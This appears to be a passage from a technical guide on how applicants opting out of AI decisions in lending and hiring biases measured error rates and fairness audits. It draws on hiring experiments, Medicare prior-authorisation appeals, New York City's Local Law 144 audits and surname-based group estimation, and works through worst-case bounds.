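The test scores are more informative than the 78%. Applicants took a standardised test after the interview. Those who had chosen the AI averaged 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, against 3.37 and 49.8 for those who had chosen the human. These gaps are roughly 0.23 and 0.13 standard deviations, based on Jabarian and Henkel's regression results. They shrank by about a quarter after adjusting for information the firm had on record, such as gender, the source of the application and how much detail the applicant had supplied.

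If we take these figures at face value, people with similar files but different abilities made different choices, so the data are missing not at random. The pattern would also worry an employer, because the stronger applicants avoided the AI. An employer that didn't use a test could not have seen this.

However, the scores cover only about 3,400 of the 13,079 people who chose an interviewer, since many applicants never reached the test. Their choice of interviewer may also have affected who reached it and how well they did. To address this, Jabarian and Henkel compared people who chose the AI with those assigned to it, and people who chose a human recruiter with those assigned to one. The differences were in the same direction, but after adjustment three of the four were no longer statistically significant, and the fourth was borderline.

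This second comparison isn't very sensitive for the AI. Most people assigned to the AI would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the two groups are mostly the same kind of people, and even a real difference between those who prefer an AI and those who prefer a human would look small. I therefore consider the selection likely but not established.

The choice may also affect the human's decision. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the same experiment to model what happens when a firm treats the choice of interviewer as a signal of ability. In their model, a firm that offers the choice but ignores the signal makes worse hires, while workers gain. If the firm uses the signal and applicants don't realise, it hires more accurately, but applicants with low ability lose out. If applicants do realise, they choose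 strategically, and those with low ability are still worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

These results come from a model and concern interviewers, but they suggest that the mix of people who opt out could change as people learn how human reviewers treat them. If applicants hear a rumour that loan officers are suspicious of anyone who opts out, some with good files will stop opting out. A model of opting out that fitted well in the first year could then be wrong in the second. The log should therefore record whether the human reviewer knew that the applicant had opted out. In the experiment, recruiters knew about the choice when people applied in person but not when they applied remotely.

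### When the only alternative was to drop out

Other experiments measured how many people drop out when a process involves AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomised 3,296 applicants. The control group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part. Of those asked to record answers for a person or AI to assess later, 40% did.

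The experiment also tested whether the AI caused that drop. Among people who had to record answers, some were told in the invitation that an AI would assess them, and others that the hiring team would. Completion was only 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.170). Most people who left seem to have disliked the recorded interview itself. In a separate survey experiment with 606 people, participants thought that recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and that employers invited more applicants to them.

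The recorded interviews also changed who remained. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one, while in the control group women and men were equally likely to continue. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race. The interviews did not mainly deter weak candidates. Among the tenth of applicants with the most experience, 89% continued in the control group and 36% completed a recorded interview.

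*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment that recorded people who chose not to apply, whom a lender normally can't observe. Participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements, from purely human to purely AI evaluation. Compared with human evaluation, AI evaluation lowered the application rate by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Arrangements that combined a human with an AI also deterred some people.

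The researchers then had the AI score every application, in effect producing shadow scores for those that people had decided not to submit. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task were the most put off by the AI, yet it gave them the highest scores of any subgroup. An employer that looked only at the applications it received would have missed many of the people its model rated best. A high score from the model doesn't prove that someone would do the job well, and the stakes in an online experiment are small.

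An analyst shouldn't assume which group will opt out more, because women don't always avoid AI. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for a technology job, apparently because women expected less prejudice from it.

### What job seekers say they value

A survey experiment gives some reason to doubt that opt-outs would rise whenever a model got worse, so the opt-out rate may not work as an early warning. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed each of 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied at random in six respects, including who made the decision, whether applicants could ask for a human from the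 start, and whether the system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Randomising the features in this way, in what is called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers work out how much each one affects people's choices.

Wang and colleagues found that an opt-out raised the chance that someone would choose a system by 12.9 percentage points. An appeal raised it by 15.6 points, and having a human make the decision after suggestions from the AI raised it by 28.7. The effect of the opt-out hardly changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a change of less than 5 points as negligible, and the change was also negligible under a stricter limit of 3 points.

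But none of the survey participants actually opted out. Someone can value the right to opt out and never use it, and the survey attached no downside to opting out, whereas a real applicant might have to wait weeks for a human decision. Participants also saw the error rate as a number, which real applicants rarely do. So the finding doesn't show that the actual opt-out rate would stay the same if a model got worse. It does mean a lender shouldn't treat a steady opt-out rate as a sign that its model still works.

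### Effort, defaults and wording

The way a company offers a choice affects both how many people opt out and who they are. In the Philippine experiment, 22% of applicants chose a human interviewer when the firm gave them the choice. When the firm assigned applicants to the AI, only about 5% of the interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but ticking a box is much easier than ending a job interview.

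The wording of a notice can also affect who takes part. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a Stanford working paper, describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the notice disclosed that AI would match people with employers than when it mentioned human matching or didn't say who or what would do the matching. The mix of participants also changed, and expectations about AI mattered most among people with a background in science or technology. The drop in participation is much larger than the 3-point effect in the experiment by Avery and colleagues, perhaps because their applicants learned who would assess them only after applying.

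Medical researchers have much longer experience with people refusing to share data, in their case health records. De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2023. In the one study that tried both defaults, 21% of patients agreed when they had to opt in, while 95.6% remained when they were included unless they opted out. Where patients had to opt in, those who agreed tended to be better educated and better off. A 2009 review in the *BMJ* by Kho and colleagues also found differences between patients who consented and those who didn't, but with no consistent direction or size. Decades of medical studies therefore don't provide a correction that lenders could apply to their own data.

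Opt-out rates can change quickly. England's National Data Opt-out lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in a single month in 2021, after publicity about a plan to collect data from family doctors. People who opt out because of a news story may be quite different from those who opted out in earlier years. However, these patients were refusing a use of their data, and their own treatment didn't depend on that choice.

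Car insurance is closer to lending, because the people who refuse have a direct financial interest in how the company rates them. Jin and Vasserman studied a US insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let it monitor their driving for a while. Safer drivers were more likely to accept. Loan applicants might behave similarly if they can guess how a model will rate them. Those who opt out would then be worse risks than those who stay, the reverse of what the interview experiment suggests for ability. Drivers who accepted also became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them, so a simple comparison of the two groups' accidents would have exaggerated their initial difference in risk.

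*The Optimal Opt-In Option*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that people with less digital literacy are less likely to use opt-outs, which adds to bias in algorithms. This is plausible when the opt-out is a link buried at the bottom of a web page, but less so when an agent reads the opt-out right aloud.

It might seem that a lender could protect its data by keeping the opt-out rate low. Apart from the legal risk of making a right hard to use, this may not work. Let p be the share of people who leave. For any average, such as income, the error from using stayers to represent everyone is:

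average for stayers − average for everyone = p × (average for stayers − average for leavers)

If 20% of applicants opt out and they earn $2,000 less on average than those who stay, the stayers' average income is $400 higher than the average for all applicants. If a more awkward opt-out form cuts the rate to 4%, but those who still opt out earn $10,000 less on average than the stayers, the error is still $400. Whenever the form or the notice changes, the lender should therefore compare the files of people who opted out before and after the change and refit its model of opting out, even if the rate has fallen.

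## Measuring error rates when some people were never scored

The formula for the error in the stayers' average income also works for error rates, but a lender must first decide whose error rate it wants to measure.

### Choosing the target population

If a loan officer decides every leaver's case and the lender will never run the model on leavers, the model can't wrongly deny them. Its wrongful-denial rate among stayers is then the right figure for the model in use. Similarly, the medical statisticians Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that researchers should test a prediction model in the population and setting it is meant for, not on whatever dataset is convenient.

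The same figure is misleading if the lender presents it as the error rate for all applicants. Comparing it across two reports is also misleading if the opt-out rate changed in between, because the reports then cover different groups of people.

A lender may also move the model to a place where nobody has the right to opt out, so it will score the kind of people who opted out elsewhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that good results in one clinic don't guarantee good results in another, because patients and measurement procedures differ between clinics and change over time. Different opt-out laws are another reason to expect performance to differ. In simulations, Chauhan and colleagues found that models could perform much worse on the full target population than on the selected patients. Their models had also learned only from the selected patients, so the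 drop combines a training problem with a measurement problem.

### How far the stayers' rate is from the full rate

Let p be the share of people who leave, among those who would repay. The rate for all of them is a weighted average:

rate for all = (1 − p) × rate for stayers + p × rate for leavers

Subtracting the stayers' rate from both sides gives:

rate for all − rate for stayers = p × (rate for leavers − rate for stayers)

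The leavers' rate here is the share the model would wrongly deny if it scored them. In the running example, suppose the model treats the 10,000 good borrowers like this:

| | Stayers | Model wrongly denies | Leavers | Model would wrongly deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,600 | 760 (10%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| Group B | 1,500 | 180 (12%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Both groups | 9,100 | 940 (10.3%) | 900 | 210 (23.3%) |

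The stayers' rate is 940/9,100, or 10.3%. The rate for everyone is 1,150/10,000, or 11.5%. The formula gives the same gap: 9% × (23.3% − 10.3%) is about 1.2 percentage points. If the lender used this model where people had no right to opt out, and the same people applied, it would wrongly deny 1,150 of them, compared with the about 1,033 it would expect from the stayers' rate.

The model's error rate would be more than twice as high for leavers as for stayers, but the stayers' rate is only 1.2 points off the true overall rate because leavers are a small share of the total. Two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so the stayers' rate can't be off by more than p, the share who leave. If 1% of good borrowers leave, the stayers' rate is within 1 point of the true rate, however much leavers differ from stayers. An error of one point still matters if the rate itself is only 2%. The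 limit for any one group depends on the share missing from that group, and a quarter of group B is missing (the next section covers gaps between groups).

The lender's log doesn't contain p, because it doesn't show which of the people who opted out would repay. In this example p equals the logged opt-out rate of 9%, but only because good and bad borrowers in each group opt out equally often. If good borrowers opt out more often than bad ones, p is higher than the logged rate.

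To measure how often it wrongly turns away people who would repay overall, the lender must combine the model's denials of stayers with the loan officers' denials of leavers. Neither 10.3% nor 11.5% is that combined rate. If the officers wrongly denied 20% of the 900 leavers, the combined rate would be 1,120/10,000, or 11.2%.

### Worst-case bounds

A real lender doesn't know how the model would have treated the leavers, so it can't calculate the 11.5%, but it can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. If the model would have approved all 900 leavers, the rate for everyone is 940/10,000, or 9.4%. If it would have denied them all, the rate is 1,840/10,000, or 18.4%.

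The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives bounds of this kind from the law of total probability, which here is just the weighted average above. The rate for leavers must lie between 0 and 1, so:

(1 − p) × rate for stayers ≤ rate for all ≤ (1 − p) × rate for stayers + p

The distance between the bounds is p, the share missing. Without further assumptions, the data can't rule out any value between them.

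Having more applicants wouldn't narrow the gap between the bounds. With 9,100 stayers, the 10.3% figure has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. A hundred times as many applicants would cut that margin to 0.06 points, but if 9% of them left, the bounds would still be 9 points apart. A report that gives only the margin of error therefore makes the figure for all applicants look far more certain than it is.

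The stayers' rate is always within the bounds, but in this example it is close to the lower one. The model wrongly denies only about a tenth of stayers and, as with any low measured error rate, the rate for leavers could be much higher but not much lower.

Critics object that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran played it down in 1977 for this reason. Manski himself thinks researchers should accept wide bounds when the data support nothing narrower. He argues that the usual alternative, assuming that the missing people resemble the observed ones, is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. In our example, assuming that the model would treat leavers like stayers replaces the bounds with a single, incorrect figure of 10.3%.

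Whether the bounds are too wide depends on the decision the lender has to make. If its policy allows a wrongful-denial rate of up to 20%, the bounds show that the model complies. If the limit is 11%, the stayers' rate is within the limit but the true rate is above it, and the bounds correctly leave it uncertain whether the model complies. A later section explains how to narrow the bounds.

### What the lender really knows

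So far, the example has assumed that the lender knows two things it wouldn't know in practice. One is that 900 of the leavers would repay. The log records only that 1,125 applicants left. If the lender doesn't know which of them would repay, the bounds widen slightly, to 9.2% (if all 1,125 would repay and the model would approve them) and 20.2% (if all would repay and the model would deny them). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows that rates of this kind are harder to bound than simple averages because the missing outcomes affect the denominator as well as the numerator.

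The other assumption, a known count of 940 wrongly denied stayers, matters much more. Suppose the model denied 2,000 stayers in total and approved 8,160 who later repaid. If all 2,000 denials were right, the stayers' wrongful-denial rate is 0%. If all were wrong, it is 2,000/10,160, or 19.7%. Including the leavers raises the upper bound to 27.7%, so in this example denials cause more of the uncertainty than opt-outs do.

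### Appeals are a second biased sample

A human checks some of the model's denials on appeal, but these checks may not fill that gap because the people who appeal also select themselves. They may have unusually strong cases or be unusually persistent.

Suppose the model denies 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and a reviewer overturns 40 of those denials, an overturn rate of 40%. Even if the reviewer is always right, we know only that at least 40 of the 1,000 denials were wrong and at least 60 were right. The other 900 could all have been right or all wrong, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. As before, the gap between the bounds equals the share of people with missing data, here the 90% who never appealed.

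Appeals therefore do little to narrow the range of possible wrongful-denial rates. If the 2,000 denied stayers appealed and won at the same rates, the range for stayers would shrink only from 0–19.7% to 1.0–18.7%.

In the US, insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme, require *prior authorisation* (approval in advance) for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports 4.1 million full or partial denials in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals over stays in skilled nursing facilities succeed even more often, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization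 Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG).

| | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 40% | 4% to 94% |
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The last column again assumes that every appeal decision was right. The lower bound can rise just because more people appeal. KFF found that 7.5% of denials were appealed in 2019, and over 80% of appeals also succeeded that year. The lower bound was therefore about 6% in 2019, compared with 9% in 2024, but this increase doesn't show that the original decisions got worse.

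*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) also provides an independent check for 2019. OIG took a random sample of the denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June that year. Coding experts and, where necessary, doctors reviewed 247 eligible cases. Based on these reviews, the report estimates that 13.3% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. Using the success rate of appeals to estimate the share of wrong denials would have overstated that share about sixfold.

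Counting only the reversed denials would have produced the opposite mistake. HHS OIG estimated that insurers had reversed just 343 of that week's 1,631 wrong denials within three months, so the count would have missed about four-fifths of them.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the appeal may have supplied a document missing from the first request. Insurers may also have their own reasons to approve an appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* reports that losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that among large insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded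 in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has the automatic independent review. This pattern is consistent with the incentive, but the markets differ in many other ways.

The rules behind those 2025 figures don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals. Without that number, nobody can calculate bounds, and an insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have received no appeals. A lender that reports an overturn rate should therefore also report how many people it denied and how many of them appealed.

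These insurers' decisions came from people as well as software, so the percentages don't predict what will happen with loans. The reviews also differ, because a doctor can check a refused scan against the coverage rules by reading the file, while a loan reviewer can only predict whether a denied applicant would have repaid. But if the reviewer overturns the denial and the applicant takes the loan, the lender eventually learns whether someone its model would have rejected repays. An overturn based on the original file is better evidence that the model made an error with the information it had than an overturn based on new facts.

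### Which measures move

Opt-outs affect some performance measures more than others, depending on who leaves. *Calibration* is how closely predicted chances match results. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the people it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay. *Precision* here means the share of approved applicants who repay. The *AUC*, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

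van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains why these measures respond differently when a hospital's mix of patients changes. Calibration depends on how often people with given features have the outcome. Error rates and the AUC depend on which features people with a given outcome have. Applied to opt-outs, this reasoning gives:

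| Measure | Leaving depends only on recorded features | Leaving depends only on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Stays the same if the model is accurate for every kind of applicant | Changes |
| Precision | Usually changes | Changes |
| Wrongful-denial rate | Usually changes | Stays the same |
| AUC | Usually changes | Stays the same |

Real opt-outs probably depend on both, in which case none of the four is safe. The middle column describes opt-outs that are missing at random. That assumption makes it possible to correct the stayers' wrongful-denial rate, but without the correction the rate may still be wrong for everyone as a whole.

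The 1,500 phone applicants in group B from the previous section show how testing only the people who stayed can distort a calibration check. In one scenario, good borrowers were more likely to leave, with a stay ratio of 0.64. The stayers repaid 80% of the time, but the rate for all 1,500 would have been 86%. A model that correctly gave everyone an 86% chance of repaying would seem to overestimate repayment when tested on the stayers. An analyst might then lower its predictions to match, making them less accurate for the full group.

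van Amsterdam expects models that predict a future outcome from present features, as a credit model does, to keep their calibration and change in AUC when the mix of people shifts. A review of heart disease models supported this, since the AUC of models that predicted future illness varied more between studies than that of models that diagnosed existing illness. But only 16 of the 1,170 tests were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

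Unlike precision, error rates and the AUC also depend on the missing outcomes of denied applicants. Rambachan and colleagues examined 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. If applicants without a loan would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same features, the AUC of a test model was 0.637. If they might have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often, the AUC could be between 0.575 and 0.705. Some of these applicants had turned down the bank's offer, so the case is a little closer to opting out than one where the bank made every choice. But the bank could compute a score for everyone, so it knew more than a lender that can't score people who opt out.

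### False improvements

Suppose the lender scored everyone last year and found a wrongful-denial rate of 11.5%. This year the right to opt out takes effect, and the measured rate falls to 10.3%, even though the model hasn't changed and the same kinds of people apply. The rate fell by about a tenth because many of the people on whom the model did worst opted out and are no longer counted.

This effect can even hide worse performance. If the lender introduced a new version that wrongly denied 1 percentage point more of every group, the stayers' rate would be 11.3%, still below last year's figure. The AUC can be misleading in the same way. Applicants with a roughly even chance of repaying are the hardest to rank, so the AUC tends to rise if they leave.

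The change can also go the other way. KFF describes "gold card" schemes, in which insurers exempt doctors from prior authorisation if the insurer almost always approves their requests. The remaining requests are more doubtful on average, so an insurer's approval rate may fall even if it judges requests as before.

The lender should compare two versions of a model by running both on the same stayers. This removes the effect of a change in who opts out, but not the gap left by denied applicants. When comparing the years before and after the right took effect, the lender should report the opt-out rate and the bounds next to each figure. Last year's 11.5% lies between this year's bounds of 9.4% and 18.4%, so the records don't show a change in the rate for all applicants.

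## Auditing fairness when groups opt out at different rates

Leaving out the 900 leavers lowers the lender's overall wrongful-denial rate by only 1.2 percentage points, but it narrows the gap between groups by 4.25 points. Among stayers, the model wrongly denies 10% of good borrowers in group A and 12% in group B, a gap of 2 points. If it scored everyone, it would wrongly deny 820 of the 8,000 good borrowers in group A (10.25%) and 330 of the 2,000 in group B (16.5%), a gap of 6.25 points.

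The overall figure hides this because most good borrowers belong to group A, where few people leave. Applying the previous section's error formula to each group and subtracting gives:

full gap − measured gap = p_B × (leavers' rate − stayers' rate in B) − p_A × (leavers' rate − stayers' rate in A)

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of each group's good borrowers who leave. Group B's opt-outs shrink the measured gap by 25% × (30 − 12), or 4.5 points, and group A's widen it by 5% × (15 − 10), or 0.25 points, so the measured gap is 4.25 points too small. Even with equal opt-out rates, say 10% in each group, the measured gap would be wrong if the model would do much worse on group B's leavers than on group A's.

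The usual margin of error doesn't account for this. With 7,600 good borrowers among the stayers in one group and 1,500 in the other, the margin on the 2-point gap is about 1.8 points, so an analyst would report a gap between 0.2 and 3.8 points. The full gap is well outside that range.

### Bounds on the gap

The previous section's worst-case bounds can be calculated for each group separately:

| | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
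|---|---|---|
| Group A | 760/8,000 = 9.5% | 1,160/8,000 = 14.5% |
| Group B | 180/2,000 = 9% | 680/2,000 = 34% |

The gap is largest, at 24.5 points, if group B is at its highest possible rate and group A at its lowest. In the reverse case it is −5.5 points, meaning the model treats group A worse. The range is 30 points wide, which is the sum of the two groups' opt-out shares. Without further assumptions, the lender can't tell which group fares worse. It could be sure that group B fares worse only if the model wrongly denied more than 19.3% of group B's stayers, which would put group B's lowest possible rate above group A's highest, 14.5%. For a real lender, the missing outcomes of denied applicants would widen the range further.

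### When a fair model looks unfair

Opt-outs can also create a gap between groups. Suppose the model would wrongly deny 12% of good borrowers in each group if it scored everyone. In group B, 500 of the 2,000 good borrowers opt out. They mostly have strong files and can wait for a loan officer, so the model would wrongly deny only 15 of them (3%). The other 225 wrongful denials are among the 1,500 who stay, so group B's measured rate is 15%. If the people who opt out of group A resemble those who stay, group A's measured rate is 12%. The audit then shows a 3-point gap that would not exist if nobody could opt out. It is plausible that people who opt out would have stronger files, because the applicants who chose a human recruiter in the Philippine experiment tended to have higher test scores.

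The gap is still real for the applicants who stayed. Those in Group B face a 15% chance of a wrongful denial, and the strong applicants who left don't reduce that risk. The model's fairness therefore depends on whether the audit is about the people who stayed or about all applicants, including those who opted out.

### Three audit questions

**Is the model fair to the people it scores?** This question concerns only the people who haven't opted out, so the opt-outs don't bias the answer. In the running example, the gap is 2 points. A lender checking whether its model mistreats current applicants should start with this figure.

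**Is the whole process fair to everyone who applies?** This includes the loan officers' decisions on leavers. The answer depends heavily on how good the officers are, even if they treat both groups identically:

| Officers wrongly deny | Combined rate, group A | Combined rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of good leavers | 9.75% | 10.25% | 0.5 points |
| 20% of good leavers | 10.5% | 14% | 3.5 points |
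| 30% of good leavers | 11% | 16.5% | 5.5 points |

A process can be unequal even if each part passes its own audit. If the model wrongly denied 10% of stayers in both groups and the officers wrongly denied 20% of leavers in both groups, the combined rates would be 10.5% for group A and 12.5% for group B. The difference arises only because more of group B opt out and face the officers' higher error rate. To find it, the lender has to audit the two routes together, which is difficult because nobody knows whether the applicants the officers denied would have repaid.

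A difference in opt-out rates doesn't show whether one group finds it harder to opt out. In the lender's log, group B opts out more only because more of its members apply by phone. Nine in ten of group A's applicants have to find the link online, so group A may have worse access. The lender should compare, within each channel, how many people in each group saw the notice, started a request and finished it. It should also compare how long they waited for a human decision, since the right is of little use to someone who needs a car on Monday but has to wait three weeks.

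People also need to know what they would be choosing. In its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, urged California's regulator to make notices name any alternative that people can request. New York City's experience suggests that publishing a notice isn't enough. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't realistically be expected to find or use the notices and audits that the city's law requires.

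An auditor can't answer any of these questions from the 6.25-point gap. The gap matters if someone plans to use or sell the model where people can't opt out.

### How New York City counts people

That law, Local Law 144, has produced the largest public collection of fairness audits with missing group data. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city unless the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

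These audits compare *selection rates*, the share of each group that the tool moves forward, or, for tools that give scores, the share who score above the median. They therefore don't need to know how well anyone later did the job. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main measure:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

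Employers must notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws, if available. Employers don't have to offer an alternative, though, so New Yorkers have a weaker right than the one California is introducing.

People who get an alternative process can be missing from the audit. The employer must publish how many of the people the tool assessed had an unknown sex or race, but the published summary has no line for people the tool never assessed. The rule's wording also seems to allow two different selection rates. Suppose 100 women apply, 20 of them use an alternative process, and the tool selects 36 of the other 80. The selection rate is 45% among the women the tool assessed, but 36% among all the women who applied. An auditor who uses the 36% figure treats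 the 20 women as if the tool had rejected them.

Opt-outs could also leave a small group without an impact ratio. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the impact-ratio calculation, although the summary must still give its size and selection rate. Suppose a group makes up 2.5% of 10,000 applicants. If 40% of its members opt out and only 5% of everyone else does, its share of the remaining data falls to 1.6%, below the 2% limit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) criticises this exemption because the omitted groups are often the ones most exposed to bias.

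### An impact ratio with 250 unknowns

DCWP's rule includes an invented example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 people the tool assessed, whose sex or race was unknown.

The rule doesn't specify how many of the 250 the tool selected. Suppose it was 125, and that race was unknown for all 250. The impact ratio then depends on who they were:

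| Who the 250 were | White rate | Black rate | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 51.7% | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 22 rejected people were Black and the other 228 were Asian | 51.7% | 41.3% | Just under 0.80 |
| Everyone selected was White and everyone rejected was Black | 58.2% | 33.0% | 0.57 |
| Everyone selected was Black and everyone rejected was White | 44.7% | 57.3% | 1.00 |

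So 22 people out of 250 are enough to push the ratio below four-fifths. In the last row the disparity reverses, and the ratio for White applicants is 0.78.

An auditor can narrow the range by publishing how many of the unknowns the tool selected. Without that number, readers must allow for it having selected all or none of them, so the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 26.6% to 65.6%. Once they know the tool selected 125 of them, the range narrows to 33.0–57.3%.

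### What the published audits show

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 Local Law 144 audits published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several had far more applicants with missing information than without. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) found that the share of applicants with missing information ranged from under 3% to over 50%. NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, describes one audit that used 10 million applications and excluded almost 40 million more because the applicant's race was unknown.

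To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each group's selection rate. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are of unknown group, then:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

They divided these bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group. Most reported impact ratios were above 0.8, but 70% could have been below it. The 70% figure allows for everyone with missing information belonging to a single group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%, which is still a lot for audits that employers use to reassure applicants.

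The published audits may not be typical, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits for only 5% and notices for 3%, as CDT told California's regulator. New York's State Comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

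Missing group data don't always change what an auditor recommends. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits on US census survey data, each of which picked the best of five ways to train or adjust a model. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the choice 37% of the time, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it 54% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 37% might have blamed the missing labels for ordinary instability.

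Tomar's simulation doesn't contradict Gerchick and colleagues. Tomar hid the labels from the training methods but kept all of them for measuring the results, so the simulation tested which method an auditor would choose, not whether the measured gap was right. A rerun also drew a new sample of data, which made the baseline less stable than changing only the seed would have.

### Estimating groups from names and addresses

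US lenders generally may not ask people who apply for a car loan about their race, so an auditor of the running example would probably have to estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of group B and 1 in every 10,000 of group A. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are 40 × 4 to 60 × 1, or a 73% chance.

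The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. It works less well for telling Black and White Americans apart than for identifying groups with more distinctive surnames, because many Black and White families share surnames. When the surname is shared, the estimate depends mostly on the address, which is little help in a mixed neighbourhood. A name changed at marriage can also cause errors.

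The measured gap also depends on how the auditor uses the estimate. One option is to assign people to a group only if their estimated chance of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%. The people who pass tend to live in segregated areas, and if lenders approve fewer people in those areas for other reasons, the gap will look too large. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness under unawareness*, set out to explain why such cut-offs had tended to exaggerate disparities in practice. The alternative is to count our applicant as 0.73 of a person in group B and 0.27 of a person in group A. This makes the gap look too small if people with the same surname and area get different decisions depending on their group, because the method mixes their results together.

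Opt-outs can also make estimates of group membership wrong. Of 100 applicants with an estimated 73% chance of belonging to group B, 73 should belong to it. If a quarter of those 73 opt out, along with 5% of the 27 in group A, only 68% of the people who remain belong to group B. The 73% estimate is now too high, and the auditor can't correct it without some self-reported data.

New York City doesn't allow imputed or inferred group data in a bias audit, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's answers to frequently asked questions. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that regulators suggested an exception during a public question session, for test data but not for records of the tool's actual use. An auditor should get that exception confirmed before relying on it.

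### Why fairness adjustments can fail

Developers sometimes adjust a model so that its wrongful-denial rates or approval rates are equal across groups. If people are missing from the data, the rates will be equal only among those included. Goel and colleagues show that approval rates calculated from such data, like error rates, can be wrong however large the sample.

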